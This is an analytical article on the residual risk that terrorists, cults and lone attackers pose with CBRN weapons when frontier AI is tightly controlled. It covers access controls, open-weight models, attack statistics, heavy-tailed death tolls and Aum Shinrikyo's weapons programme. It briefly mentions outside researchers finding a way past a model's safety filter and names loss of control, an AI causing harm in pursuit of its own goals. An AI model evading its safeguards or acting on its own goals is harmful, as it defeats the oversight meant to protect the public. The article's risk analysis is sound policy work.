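# The risk that small groups and lone attackers still pose when advanced AI is under strict control

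## What residual risk means and which actors are in question

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a stated set of controls is in place and working. In AI governance, the term is used mostly in discussions of misuse. Governments and developers restrict the most capable AI models partly so that terrorists, cults and lone attackers cannot use them to kill large numbers of people, but some of that danger remains even under strict restrictions. Part of it existed before AI, and the rest comes from models that anyone can download or that a thief could copy.

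Policymakers can respond in two broad ways. They can raise the cost floor, which is the least money, skill, time and exposure to detection that an attack of a given severity requires. They can also make defensive investments, which prevent or reduce harm from an attempted attack, whoever the attacker is. Much of the debate concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, because a few people could in principle kill thousands with them.

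### Risk relative to controls

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *residual risk* as the portion of risk that remains after security measures have been applied. An estimate of residual risk is therefore meaningful only if the reader knows which measures it assumes. For example, a terrorist group is less likely to misuse a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) if the developer checks who the users are in addition to training the model to refuse dangerous requests.

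*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates how much future AI systems could raise the risk of a man-made epidemic. Righetti labels his main figures "pre-mitigation", meaning he assumes that developers add no further safeguards, so these figures don't measure the risk that would remain under strict control.

The residual risk, H(C), is the harm expected in a year under a set of controls C. The controls reduce expected harm by H(no controls) − H(C). Controls on AI models might remove nearly all the risk that AI adds and still leave H(C) about as high as it was before AI existed.

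A control can count as working without being perfect. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company strengthened the filter on one of its Claude models after outside researchers found a way past it. The new filter stops that technique in over 99% of cases, though Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model completely immune to such bypasses. A control of that quality counts as working, and any misuse that gets past it is part of the residual risk. If a developer leaves the filter off, the control is not in place, and the resulting harm is not evidence of what strict control can do.

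### The controls, and how far December 2026 falls short of them

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that define how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer. Access control, meaning any rule or technical measure that limits who can use a model or for what, therefore has to begin with the weights.

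Strict control here combines four measures. Developers secure the weights of frontier models, so that users can reach a model only through the developer's service. That service refuses dangerous requests, and the developer monitors it for misuse. Anyone who wants hazardous capabilities, such as advanced help with hacking or virology, must first pass a check on who they are and why they need them. Competent testers also examine each new model before its release. Anthropic's launch of June 2026 came close to this pattern. The company offered Claude Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards, and gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

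Refusals, monitoring and vetting all depend on the developer standing between the user and the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer no longer has that position. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* warns that users can remove the safeguards quickly and cheaply and that the developer cannot undo the release. Licence terms help little. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade.

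The arrangements of December 2026 meet this standard only in part. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, created a voluntary framework under which developers may give the US government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark that covers cyber capabilities but not skill in biology or chemistry. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Officials also asked OpenAI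 to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, which Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described as the first request of its kind before a launch. Conner (2026) treats the result as licensing in all but name in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, and argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that although no single step amounted to licensing, a company that had watched what happened to Anthropic could hardly treat the next request as optional. That seems right about the pressure on companies, but the system is hard to assess as a safety control because the White House has kept the framework secret and, as Gizmodo reported in June, officials told the federal government's main AI testing unit to pause public reports on its reviews.

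State laws add disclosure requirements. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois will follow at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). These laws make it easier to see what developers do, but largely let the companies decide who may use a model. The widest gap concerns open-weight models. The federal framework leaves them out, including Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) then reported that officials were considering extending the framework to open models.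 By November they were considering a milder plan to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, which would discourage that use without restricting it (AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by about four months on average, by Epoch AI's measure. American developers thus hold back their strongest models because of company policy and government pressure, while models a few months behind circulate freely.

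### Small actors, from a novice to a funded group

A small actor is a non-state group or individual without a state's money, territory or legal protection. A lone actor is one person, or up to five, acting without direction from an organisation or state. The limit of five comes from Righetti, who uses the older phrase "lone wolf". In his examples, direction matters more than ideology or workplace. Omar Mateen, who killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016, counts as a lone actor because he shared the ideas of the Islamic State but took no instructions from it. Bruce Ivins, the US Army scientist whom the FBI suspected of posting the anthrax letters of 2001, also counts, even though he worked in a government laboratory. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, was a small actor but not a lone actor, because more than five of its members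 worked on weapons.

Righetti also grades possible users of biological weapons by skill and budget, and the grades serve reasonably well for other weapons too.

| Actor | People and facilities | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | One to five people, none with more than an undergraduate degree, working at home | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Skilled individual | One to five people with doctorates in a relevant field, perhaps with access to a university facility | $10,000 to $1 million |
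| Funded group | Up to tens of relevant PhDs and a moderately sophisticated facility | $1 million to $100 million |
| Larger programme, possibly with state ties | More than tens of relevant PhDs in purpose-built facilities | $10 million to $1 billion |
| World-class programme, probably with state ties | Leading scientists and state-of-the-art facilities | Over $100 million, up to $10 billion |

Small actors occupy the top three rows. The novice and the skilled individual have the same money and differ only in training and access. Aum is near the upper end of the third row. It spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction, out of a fortune of between $500 million and $2 billion. South Africa's biological weapons programme cost an estimated $30 million and Iraq's $80 million. A rich cult can therefore roughly match a poor state's weapons budget, but unlike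 a state, it cannot work for years on its own territory, where no police force has the right to interfere.

Much of the concern about AI is that it could move people up this scale without the usual years of training. This effect is called uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources such as the internet. Researchers can measure it in a randomised trial, and one of Righetti's thresholds is a rise of ten percentage points in the share of science and engineering graduates who can complete a demanding piece of virology. Uplift depends on what people could use otherwise. Once anyone can download a capable open-weight model for free, a restricted frontier model may add little, even if both are far more useful than a search engine.

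The main doubt about uplift is whether AI can teach tacit knowledge, the kind of skill a surgeon or laboratory technician gains by practice and can't easily pass on in writing. If a novice lacks this knowledge, better written answers may not supply it, though they might if a model can coach the novice through failures as a mentor would. Righetti distinguishes spreading existing skills to more people from raising what the most expert can do. For small actors, spreading existing skills is the more pressing worry because there are far more novices than specialists.

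Describing actors by their skill and money leaves out determination, the persistence to try again after failure. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, ends in the actor's arrest or death with probability d, and otherwise leads to another attempt. An actor who never gives up will eventually succeed with probability p/(p + d). If p is 2% and d is 10%, numbers chosen only for illustration, this probability is one in six, compared with one in fifty for someone who quits after a single attempt. Halving p has the same effect as doubling d, and either change lowers the chance to one in eleven. The formula crudely assumes that the odds stay constant. Someone who fails for lack of skill may keep failing for the same reason, while someone who learns from each failure will do better than the formula implies.

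### Neighbouring dangers

State weapons programmes and laboratory accidents are separate from the risk posed by small groups and lone attackers. State programmes differ partly in scale (the Soviet biological programme cost an estimated $35 billion) and partly because a government can train its own models or order a domestic company to hand one over, so rules about AI companies' customers hardly constrain it. A group acting on a state's orders counts as a state actor. Laboratory accidents, such as the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union, involve no intent to harm the victims and call for better laboratory safety.

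The remaining danger is an AI system that causes harm in pursuit of its own goals. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, Barnett and Scher (2025) list this "loss of control" separately from misuse, war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in. Their category of misuse is broader than the one used here because it includes careless users as well as malicious ones. They also rate each danger under four possible futures for AI governance. Their rating for misuse is high in the future most like the present, with light regulation and open release of capable models, and low in the other three, where governments halt dangerous development, centralise it or deter one another from it. The low rating is a judgement about residual risk, not a numerical estimate.

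### Three sources of residual risk

Some attacks don't require frontier AI. According to figures Righetti collects, al-Qaeda spent about $900,000, adjusted for inflation, on the plot of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. Deleting every frontier model would leave this kind of threat unchanged, so access control cannot reduce the total risk below it. This is also the only part of the risk with a long historical record, so base rates, meaning how often such events have happened per year or per attempt, are most useful here.

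Other capabilities reach small actors late, through older or open-weight models. The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's appearance in a frontier model and the point at which a small actor can use it freely. For any capability that later appears in an open release, strict control of the frontier protects only during that lag. The episode behind the June export controls is a small example of how little a restriction achieves when other models offer the same help. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise on other models, every one it tested could produce the same demonstration, including several of its own older models and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, which covers one routine task rather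 than the most dangerous ones. A careful company also cannot lengthen the lag alone. As Özcan and colleagues point out, when one developer thinks a model is too dangerous to release openly, another may publish a similar one after minimal evaluation.

Theft or a leak can cut the lag to almost nothing. A stolen copy of current weights would give its holder today's capability with no monitoring and with safeguards that the holder could remove, although running a model of that size takes expensive hardware that a novice is unlikely to own. Unauthorised use of a restricted model on the developer's own servers, through a borrowed account or a way past the refusals, belongs in the same category because it also gives someone a capability that the developer meant to withhold. The developer can at least notice such use and close the account, but it can't do either once the weights are on someone else's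 machine.

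## How often small actors have tried to cause mass casualties

Researchers have counted much of the history of attacks that need no frontier AI. For CBRN weapons, a widely used count is the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database, which the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START) at the University of Maryland compiles from news reports and other public sources. It covers plots and attacks since 1990 by groups and individuals who had an ideological motive and acted outside any state's control. The public version, START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search*, dates from 31 December 2024, so it contains nothing from the past two years.

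### Attempts to obtain a weapon

From this database, Righetti reports 581 attempts to obtain a CBRN weapon, of which 263 (45%) succeeded. Individuals succeeded in 21 of 82 attempts (26%). Groups, small cells and unidentified actors made the other 499 attempts and succeeded in 242 (48%). The success rate for biological agents was 20% overall and 21% for individuals.

Righetti warns that these percentages are probably too high, because successes are easier to observe than failures. Someone who works on a poison in a shed for two months and gives up will go unnoticed unless the police happen to find him. If there were one unnoticed failure for every failed individual in the database, the 21 successes would come from 143 attempts, and the success rate would fall from 26% to 15%. This correction hardly changes the number of successful attempts per year, but it matters a good deal for estimating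 what would happen if more people tried.

The records also miss some successful attacks and whole categories of attacker. Some poisonings are probably mistaken for illness, and START leaves out crimes with no ideological motive. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025), START's summary of its data, describes a separate pilot database of such crimes. It has only 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, but they caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. The sources also cover countries with open courts better than others. More than a third of the individuals with known locations in START's list of attackers operated in the United States, and Binder thinks this is mainly because American courts and newspapers publish more.

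### From obtaining a weapon to killing with it

Attackers who have a weapon often fail to kill many people with it. Binder counts 593 events in the database as of the start of 2025. In 284 of them, someone carried out or attempted an attack. In the rest, the plotters gave up or the authorities stopped them. The agent itself is known to have killed people in only 65 of the 284 attacks (23%). Those 65 attacks killed 546 people over 35 years, or about 16 a year worldwide. The true toll is higher, because 28 of the attacks have no published death count. By comparison, the hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed more than five times the recorded total in one morning.

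The share of CBRN attacks that kill anyone is unremarkable. In the Global Terrorism Database, which also covers bombings and shootings, about 25% of terrorist attacks in Europe and 11% in the United States were fatal, according to Righetti. CBRN attacks stand out more for how much effort the attackers put in for so few deaths.

Many of the attackers were also not small actors in the sense used here. At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place during active insurgencies, in countries such as Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan, where armed groups often have territory and a steady income. Excluding those leaves about 162 attacks, or between four and five a year. Ideologically motivated events have also become less frequent since about 2000. No year since 2017 has had more than ten, and every attack START has recorded since 2021 took place in Ukraine or Russia. Only 28 of the 284 attacks were biological,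 and all of those since 2011 have used toxins, which are poisons made by living things and do not spread from person to person.

Criminals with no cause to advance have sometimes killed more people than terrorists. START's list of individual attackers goes back to 1932 and includes 12 people who each killed five or more, for a total of 203 deaths. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Killing a dozen people with poison evidently doesn't require scientific training, though nobody on the list killed thousands.

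### Al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and the ricin plots

In a 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, a journal published at the US military academy at West Point, Peter Bergen of the think tank New America reviewed jihadist attempts to cause mass casualties. He found little relation between how much the groups could spend and how many people their unconventional weapons killed.

Righetti cites an estimate that al-Qaeda had an income of about $30 million a year in today's money. Before the attacks of 2001, Osama bin Laden told a Pakistani nuclear scientist who had lost his job over his militant views that al-Qaeda already had material for a bomb. Bergen thinks this was almost certainly untrue. Two months after the attacks, bin Laden told a journalist that he had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent, but al-Qaeda never used any. Its branch in Iraq did set off a series of chlorine bombs from late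 2006 to mid-2007. Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against the bombers, told Bergen that people were dying from the blasts, not the chlorine. American forces killed or captured many of those responsible.

The Islamic State, which grew out of that branch, had far greater means. It had some 30,000 fighters, attracted 40,000 recruits from around the world, and at its height taxed a population larger than New York City's. It used chlorine dozens of times against Iraqi and Kurdish forces and produced mustard gas between 2015 and 2017, but Bergen judges that it failed to build an effective programme. That failure makes it less likely that a cell of ten people could build one. But the comparison is imperfect, because the Islamic State was fighting several armies at the time and chose weapons for the battlefield.

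The ricin plots were much smaller. Bergen describes three people who were trying to make the plant toxin: a militant in Britain with links to al-Qaeda in 2003, an Islamic State supporter in Cologne in 2018, and a doctor in the Indian state of Gujarat whom police arrested in 2025 over suspected links to Islamic State's Afghan affiliate. None of them used it on anyone.

### Why attackers keep choosing guns, vehicles and bombs

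Lack of education is not the main reason. Bergen and Swati Pandey looked at the schooling of 79 men behind five major attacks, from the 1993 World Trade Center bombing to the 2005 London bombings. Every mastermind had a university degree, more than half of all the attackers had attended university, and engineering was the most common subject. They used bombs and aeroplanes, although they could have attempted something more exotic. Engineers do not, however, have a virologist's training.

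Death tolls help explain the choice. Omar Mateen, with guns and no training from any terrorist group, killed about ten times as many people as the anthrax letters did, although Bruce Ivins was a leading biological weapons researcher. Drivers who ram crowds need even less preparation. One killed eight people in Manhattan in 2017 and another killed 14 in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025.

Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, draws on interviews with biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience. They think most attackers weigh benefits against drawbacks, and that disease is a poor choice for nearly any practical goal. An attacker can't time or aim an epidemic, or protect his own side without giving himself away. Bombs and guns are cheaper, quicker and more predictable. Righetti similarly reports that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State steered their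 scientists towards weapons that do not spread between people. Al-Qaeda's leaders even hesitated over the 11 September plan because it seemed too large and complicated.

Plotters also switch weapons when one proves too hard. Of the 32 CBRN plots in START's data that the plotters are known to have abandoned, 12 led to a conventional plot. In Sydney in 2017, a cell taking instructions from the Islamic State dropped a chemical plot, failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and went back to a chemical plot before the authorities stopped it. Binder notes that if a CBRN plot is likely to fail and a bombing is likely to succeed, a government that pushes a plotter from the first to the second may cause more deaths. A control that stops every chemical attack may also save fewer people than those attacks would have killed, because some of the plotters may use other weapons instead.

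This reasoning works for attackers who can achieve their aims with a bomb, such as frightening a government or getting into the news. It applies much less to the few who want as many deaths as possible, like the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo. It is hard to tell from the record how many such people there are, because most of the people in it had narrower aims.

### What a clean record can prove

No CBRN attack by a non-state group or individual since 1990 is known to have killed a thousand people. That is only partly reassuring, because a few decades without a rare event is weak evidence that the risk is negligible.

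Suppose catastrophes happen at random at a steady average rate of λ per year. The probability of seeing none in n years is then e^(−λn). A common upper limit on λ is the rate at which there would have been only a 5% chance of seeing no catastrophes. Solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ = ln(20)/n, or about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Thirty years without a catastrophe therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one per decade.

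| True rate per year | Chance of 30 years without an event |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 3% | 41% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 0.3% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 97% |

The past 30 years without a catastrophe do little to distinguish an annual rate of 0.1% from one of 1%. Such a record is only about 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, although the higher rate implies ten times as many catastrophes. Righetti estimates a 0.15% annual chance of a much narrower danger, an epidemic started by a lone actor without further help from AI. Ruling out that rate by the same test would take about 2,000 years without such an epidemic.

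Counting attacks instead of years gives the same yearly limit on the risk of catastrophe. None of the 284 attacks over 35 years ended in catastrophe, so by the rule of three at most about 1% of attacks (3/284) do. At the average of eight attacks a year, that gives a yearly limit of roughly 9%, the same as 35 years without a catastrophe give directly. Counting attacks becomes useful when their frequency changes. At four attacks a year, with the odds per attack unchanged, the limit would fall to about 4%. If AI or cheaper equipment raised the odds per attack, the old record would no longer be a guide to the new rate.

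### Heavy-tailed severity

The number of deaths per attack is harder to predict than the number of attacks. Most deadly attacks kill a few people, but the attacks of 11 September killed almost six times as many as the next deadliest in modern records. Deaths per attack have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that extreme values are rare but far more common than they would be under a bell curve. Human height does not have such a distribution, as nobody is ten times taller than average.

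Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, studied 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. For attacks that killed at least ten people, the data fit a power law, in which the probability of exactly x deaths is proportional to x^(−2.4). The chance of at least x deaths is then proportional to x^(−1.4), so it falls about 25-fold for each tenfold increase in deaths. Under this fit, an attack that kills at least ten people has about a one in 2,900 chance of killing at least 3,000. The exponent is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction, which puts the chance between one in 1,700 and one in 5,200.

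To test whether 11 September was an outlier, Clauset and Woodard removed it from the data. They drew random samples from the remaining attacks, refitted the tail each time, and calculated the chance of at least one attack as large. They repeated this with other curves, since a power law did not fit significantly better than the alternatives. This gave a probability of 11–35% over the 40 years, or 0.3–1.1% a year. Using only data up to 1998 made little difference. An analyst in 1999 could therefore have seen that an attack of that size was fairly likely, even though three decades of records contained none. Clauset and Woodard found similar odds for the single decade that followed, which implies a higher yearly rate.

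The method assumes that attacks are independent draws from one worldwide process. Clauset and Woodard acknowledge that this is an unusual way to think about terrorism, and Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that other statisticians questioned the method when the paper appeared. START's data cast some doubt on the assumption, because CBRN attacks came in surges, with separate peaks for Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. One group's decision to use such weapons can add dozens of attacks, and its defeat can end them. A published reply, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), also objects to predicting rare events from history alone.

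These objections weaken the exact percentages more than the general lesson. CBRN attacks have killed about two people each on average, but that average is a poor guide to future attacks because the distribution of deaths has a heavy tail. A single attack on the scale of 11 September would multiply the 35-year death toll by more than six. Epidemics are even harder to forecast, because there is no particular reason for a contagious disease to follow a curve fitted mostly to attacks with bombs and guns.

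### Forecasts and their record

When there are too few past attacks to estimate the risk from, governments turn to expert opinion. Righetti reports that experts in the 2005 Lugar survey put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50%.

Whether the forecast of a 50% chance within five years was right depends on what counts as an attack. The chlorine bombs in Iraq fell within that period, and START lists 12 attacks in 2010 alone, nine of them in Afghanistan. If any deliberate use of a toxic agent counts, 50% was far too low, because attacks were already happening several times a year. If the question was about killing on a scale that would justify the phrase "weapon of mass destruction", no such attack happened. Even with an agreed definition, a single forecast of 50% is almost impossible to evaluate. A standard scoring rule squares the difference between the stated probability and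 the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), so a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not an attack happens. Righetti cites a similar warning from JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, that checking predictions of rare events against the past yields little information. He also notes that two scholars of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions.

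Overestimating the threat has also done harm. The fear that Saddam Hussein might give weapons of mass destruction to al-Qaeda helped lead the United States to invade Iraq in 2003. Iraq had no such weapons. Bergen estimates that some 200,000 Iraqi civilians died in the invasion and the civil war. The group that later set off the chlorine bombs also grew out of the war.

But relying on experience alone is also a mistake. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls this the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past ones and so to treat the worst event on record as the worst that can happen. Fitting a power law partly corrects this, because it gives some probability to attacks larger than any in the data. But it still assumes that future attacks will be of the same general kind, so it can't estimate the risk from a method nobody has tried. Bergen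 ends his review with a similar warning from the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1962 about Pearl Harbor that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those nobody has thought of yet. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The US terrorism insurance programme is a precedent, since it already makes insurers estimate their losses from a hypothetical radiological bomb in Atlanta. They argue that the exercise can also calm exaggerated fears, because writing out a scenario step by step may show that it is implausible. That seems a reasonable hope for the list of scenarios and the size of the losses, but less so for the probabilities, since an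 underwriter pricing an attack that has never happened has no more evidence to check the estimate against than Lugar's experts had.

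## What Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme achieved and why it fell short

Databases of plots and attacks show how often small actors fail, but contain little about why. The reasons are clearest for Aum Shinrikyo, because several of its leaders lived to stand trial and later talked to researchers. Without AI, the cult ran the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme yet discovered and made the nerve agent that killed commuters in Tokyo in 1995.

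Much of the detail comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the team, which interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* (Bleek, 2011) drew policy lessons from the study. Bleek, who had worked on the early stages of the project, reports that nobody seems to have questioned the key members closely about biological weapons before the study, since Japanese investigators cared more about the chemical weapons that had killed people. The study still has a major gap, because the man who ran the biological work refused to talk.

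### From yoga school to mass murder

Shoko Asahara opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s, and it grew into the sect Aum Shinrikyo. By Bleek's figures, the sect had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, with tens of thousands more in Russia. US Senate investigators put its resources in 1995 at more than $1 billion. Its recruits included doctors, lawyers and scientists from Japan's best universities, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* (2025), and Laser Wars' *A Japanese Doomsday Cult's Secret Search for Laser Weapons* counts more than 300 scientists and engineers. Recruiters also looked for scientists abroad. The Senate staff report (online at the Federation of American Scientists) cites a Russian press account of forms on which prospective members chose among 24 fields of study, most often physics, chemistry and biology.

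These numbers overstate how formidable the cult was. Only a modest fraction of members gave up their outside lives, and roughly a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out the crimes themselves. Other members staffed the weapons buildings, often without knowing what the buildings were for. Aum was hardly limited by money, since the roughly $60 million it spent on weapons of mass destruction was at most about 6% of the fortune that the Senate investigators estimated.

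The cult's violence escalated gradually. In late 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body secretly burned to avoid attention. Early the next year members killed the dead man's best friend, who wanted to leave. Later in 1989 they killed Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for the families of cult members, and his wife and one-year-old son. Bleek thinks each crime made members less inhibited about committing the next, and that those who had taken part could hardly contemplate leaving.

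In 1990 Asahara and his followers stood for parliament. The campaign cost millions of dollars, and Asahara received 1,783 votes. He had been preaching that an apocalypse was coming and that only his followers would survive it. After the defeat he set out to cause it. Bleek treats the election as the apparent trigger for that change. This seems right about the cult's aims, but its members had already shown they would kill.

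### Who died, and how many

In 1990 and 1993, Aum Shinrikyo members released what they hoped were biological weapons around Tokyo. Their targets included parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two US naval bases. Nobody outside the cult seems to have fallen ill, and in 1990 the authorities didn't notice. A count that the Nuclear Threat Initiative publishes alongside Bleek's report lists six biological attacks between 1990 and 1995, all of which failed, and 12 chemical attacks.

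The chemical attacks were deadlier. According to *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, by Japan's Ministry of Justice, Asahara ordered research on the nerve agent sarin in 1993. On 27 June 1994, members released it in a residential part of Matsumoto, a city in central Japan, killing eight people and injuring 140. On 20 March 1995, five members released it on three Tokyo subway lines during the morning rush hour.

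Accounts of the Tokyo attack disagree about the number of dead because people died at different times. The Japan Times (2020) reports that 13 victims had died by the end of 1996. The 14th, Sachiko Asakawa, died in March 2020 after being bedridden with severe brain damage for 25 years. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* still gives 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured, counting people who received payments under a law to compensate Aum's victims. Its figures for the Matsumoto attack come from criminal trial records. News reports now usually give 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured, as in Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (2026). Some older accounts give 12 dead.

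The two attacks killed 14 people in Tokyo and eight in Matsumoto, who make up 22 of the 27 people ABC News counts as Aum's victims. Dividing the $60 million by 22 gives about $2.7 million per death. Righetti's figure of $900,000 for the attacks of 11 September 2001, also adjusted for inflation, gives about $300 per death, roughly 9,000 times less. The comparison is crude because it ignores thousands of injured people and includes Aum's spending on all its failed projects, but no reasonable adjustment would close a gap of that size.

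Both attacks had practical aims as well as apocalyptic ones. Schreiber (2026), in *Could the Aum Supreme Truth's deadly attack on the Tokyo subway have been averted?*, reports that three judges about to rule on a land dispute involving Aum lived near the site of the Matsumoto attack. The gas put one of them in hospital and delayed the ruling. According to the Ministry of Justice, Asahara ordered the subway attack to head off a police raid.

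### Whether the task defeated Aum

Aum is often cited as proof that weapons of mass destruction are beyond even a well-funded group. For biological weapons, there is a good argument for this view, based on tacit knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, explains it in *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. She and a colleague interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, and she concluded that the main barrier was expertise rather than access to materials or technology. American veterans told her that their programme needed about two decades before they felt they knew enough, even though it could call on scientists from Harvard and MIT. The leading virologists who staffed a new Soviet centre in the 1970s took about five years to become competent at weapons work, even with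 experienced weapons scientists to teach them.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best illustration comes from physics. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported measurements of sapphire quality so high that Western colleagues suspected them of making up the numbers. After the Soviet Union broke up, one of the Soviet scientists visited a British laboratory and showed how it was done. The Soviets had hung the sapphire from a thread greased with oil from their own skin instead of animal grease. Even after seeing this, the British needed about a year to match the results. She adds that seeing someone succeed also helps because people who know a result is possible keep trying.

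Living organisms make this worse, in her view, because they are unpredictable and experience with one doesn't carry over to another, so a group that switches agents has to start again. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said when presenting his team's findings that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. He also pointed out that Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, was a virologist, but the cult was working with bacteria.

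Aum's own history fits the contrast. The group carried out a lethal sarin attack roughly a year after Asahara ordered the agent's development, while its biological work, on and off since 1990, had harmed nobody. So the argument from difficulty holds for Aum's biological work but not for its chemical work. Even for biology it deserves somewhat less weight, because the Americans and Soviets wanted weapons that an army could rely on, and a terrorist may be content with something much less reliable. The long apprenticeships that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes are therefore better evidence that killing on a very large scale is hard than that killing anyone at all is hard.

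### Whether Aum defeated itself

Bleek finds it reassuring that a group with so much money and some relevant training got nowhere with biological weapons. But Bleek is concerned that Aum failed as much because of bungling as because the work was difficult, and that another group might make fewer mistakes.

Aum bungled much of its weapons work. Members went to Serbia to search the inventor Nikola Tesla's papers for an earthquake machine. They bought land in Australia in the hope of finding uranium, and took an interest in giant mirrors in space. They moved quickly from one project to the next and gave little thought to technical problems. Before the 1990 attacks, the cult's own tests had not clearly shown that its biological material could harm anything, but it went ahead anyway.

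Nobody was in a position to tell Asahara that his weapons projects were failing. CNAS reports that the lieutenants who ran them often exaggerated their progress to win his favour. A former member told Danzig that Asahara blamed the failures on the Americans, who he believed had talked up bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

Aum's many difficulties are more reassuring if they had separate causes. Bleek thinks that if Aum had overcome the obstacle that probably stopped it, several others would still have stood in the way. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has five stages and the group has a 30% chance of getting through each. Its chance of finishing is 0.3^5, or about one in 400. Removing one obstacle completely raises that to only about one in 120. But if bad management lowered the odds at every stage, a better-run group might have an 80% chance at each, and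 so about a one in three chance of finishing.

In the podcast, the interviewer asked Ben Ouagrham-Gormley roughly what would follow if the next group happened to have a good manager. She answered that secrecy itself produces bad management. People hiding a weapons programme keep their scientists apart, so those who could solve a problem never hear of it. They also appoint people they trust over people who know the subject. Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal ones, and South Africa put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities.

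The argument that secrecy undermines weapons work is persuasive for secret programmes in general, but it explains less about Aum. The Japanese police left the cult alone for years, partly because the law gave religious organisations strong protection. Aum also sued its critics, filing more than 60 lawsuits in the 18 months after it gained legal status as a religion. Its members treated Asahara as infallible, so they would probably have done poor science even without any need to hide. The beliefs that made them want an apocalypse also made them bad at checking their work, and that link may offer some protection against other apocalyptic cults. It offers none against a disciplined group with a political grievance, although CTC Sentinel found that such groups have so far produced only relatively crude weapons.

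### Persistence, and the police who let it continue

The most worrying part of the case is Aum's persistence. Its leaders responded to failure by trying again, and going unpunished emboldened them. Danzig found it striking that they "kept coming back to this". The cult's six biological attacks all failed, probably for similar reasons, and it succeeded only after turning to chemical weapons. A persistent group can switch methods as well as retry the same one, and a low success rate with one kind of weapon is weak evidence about its chances with another.

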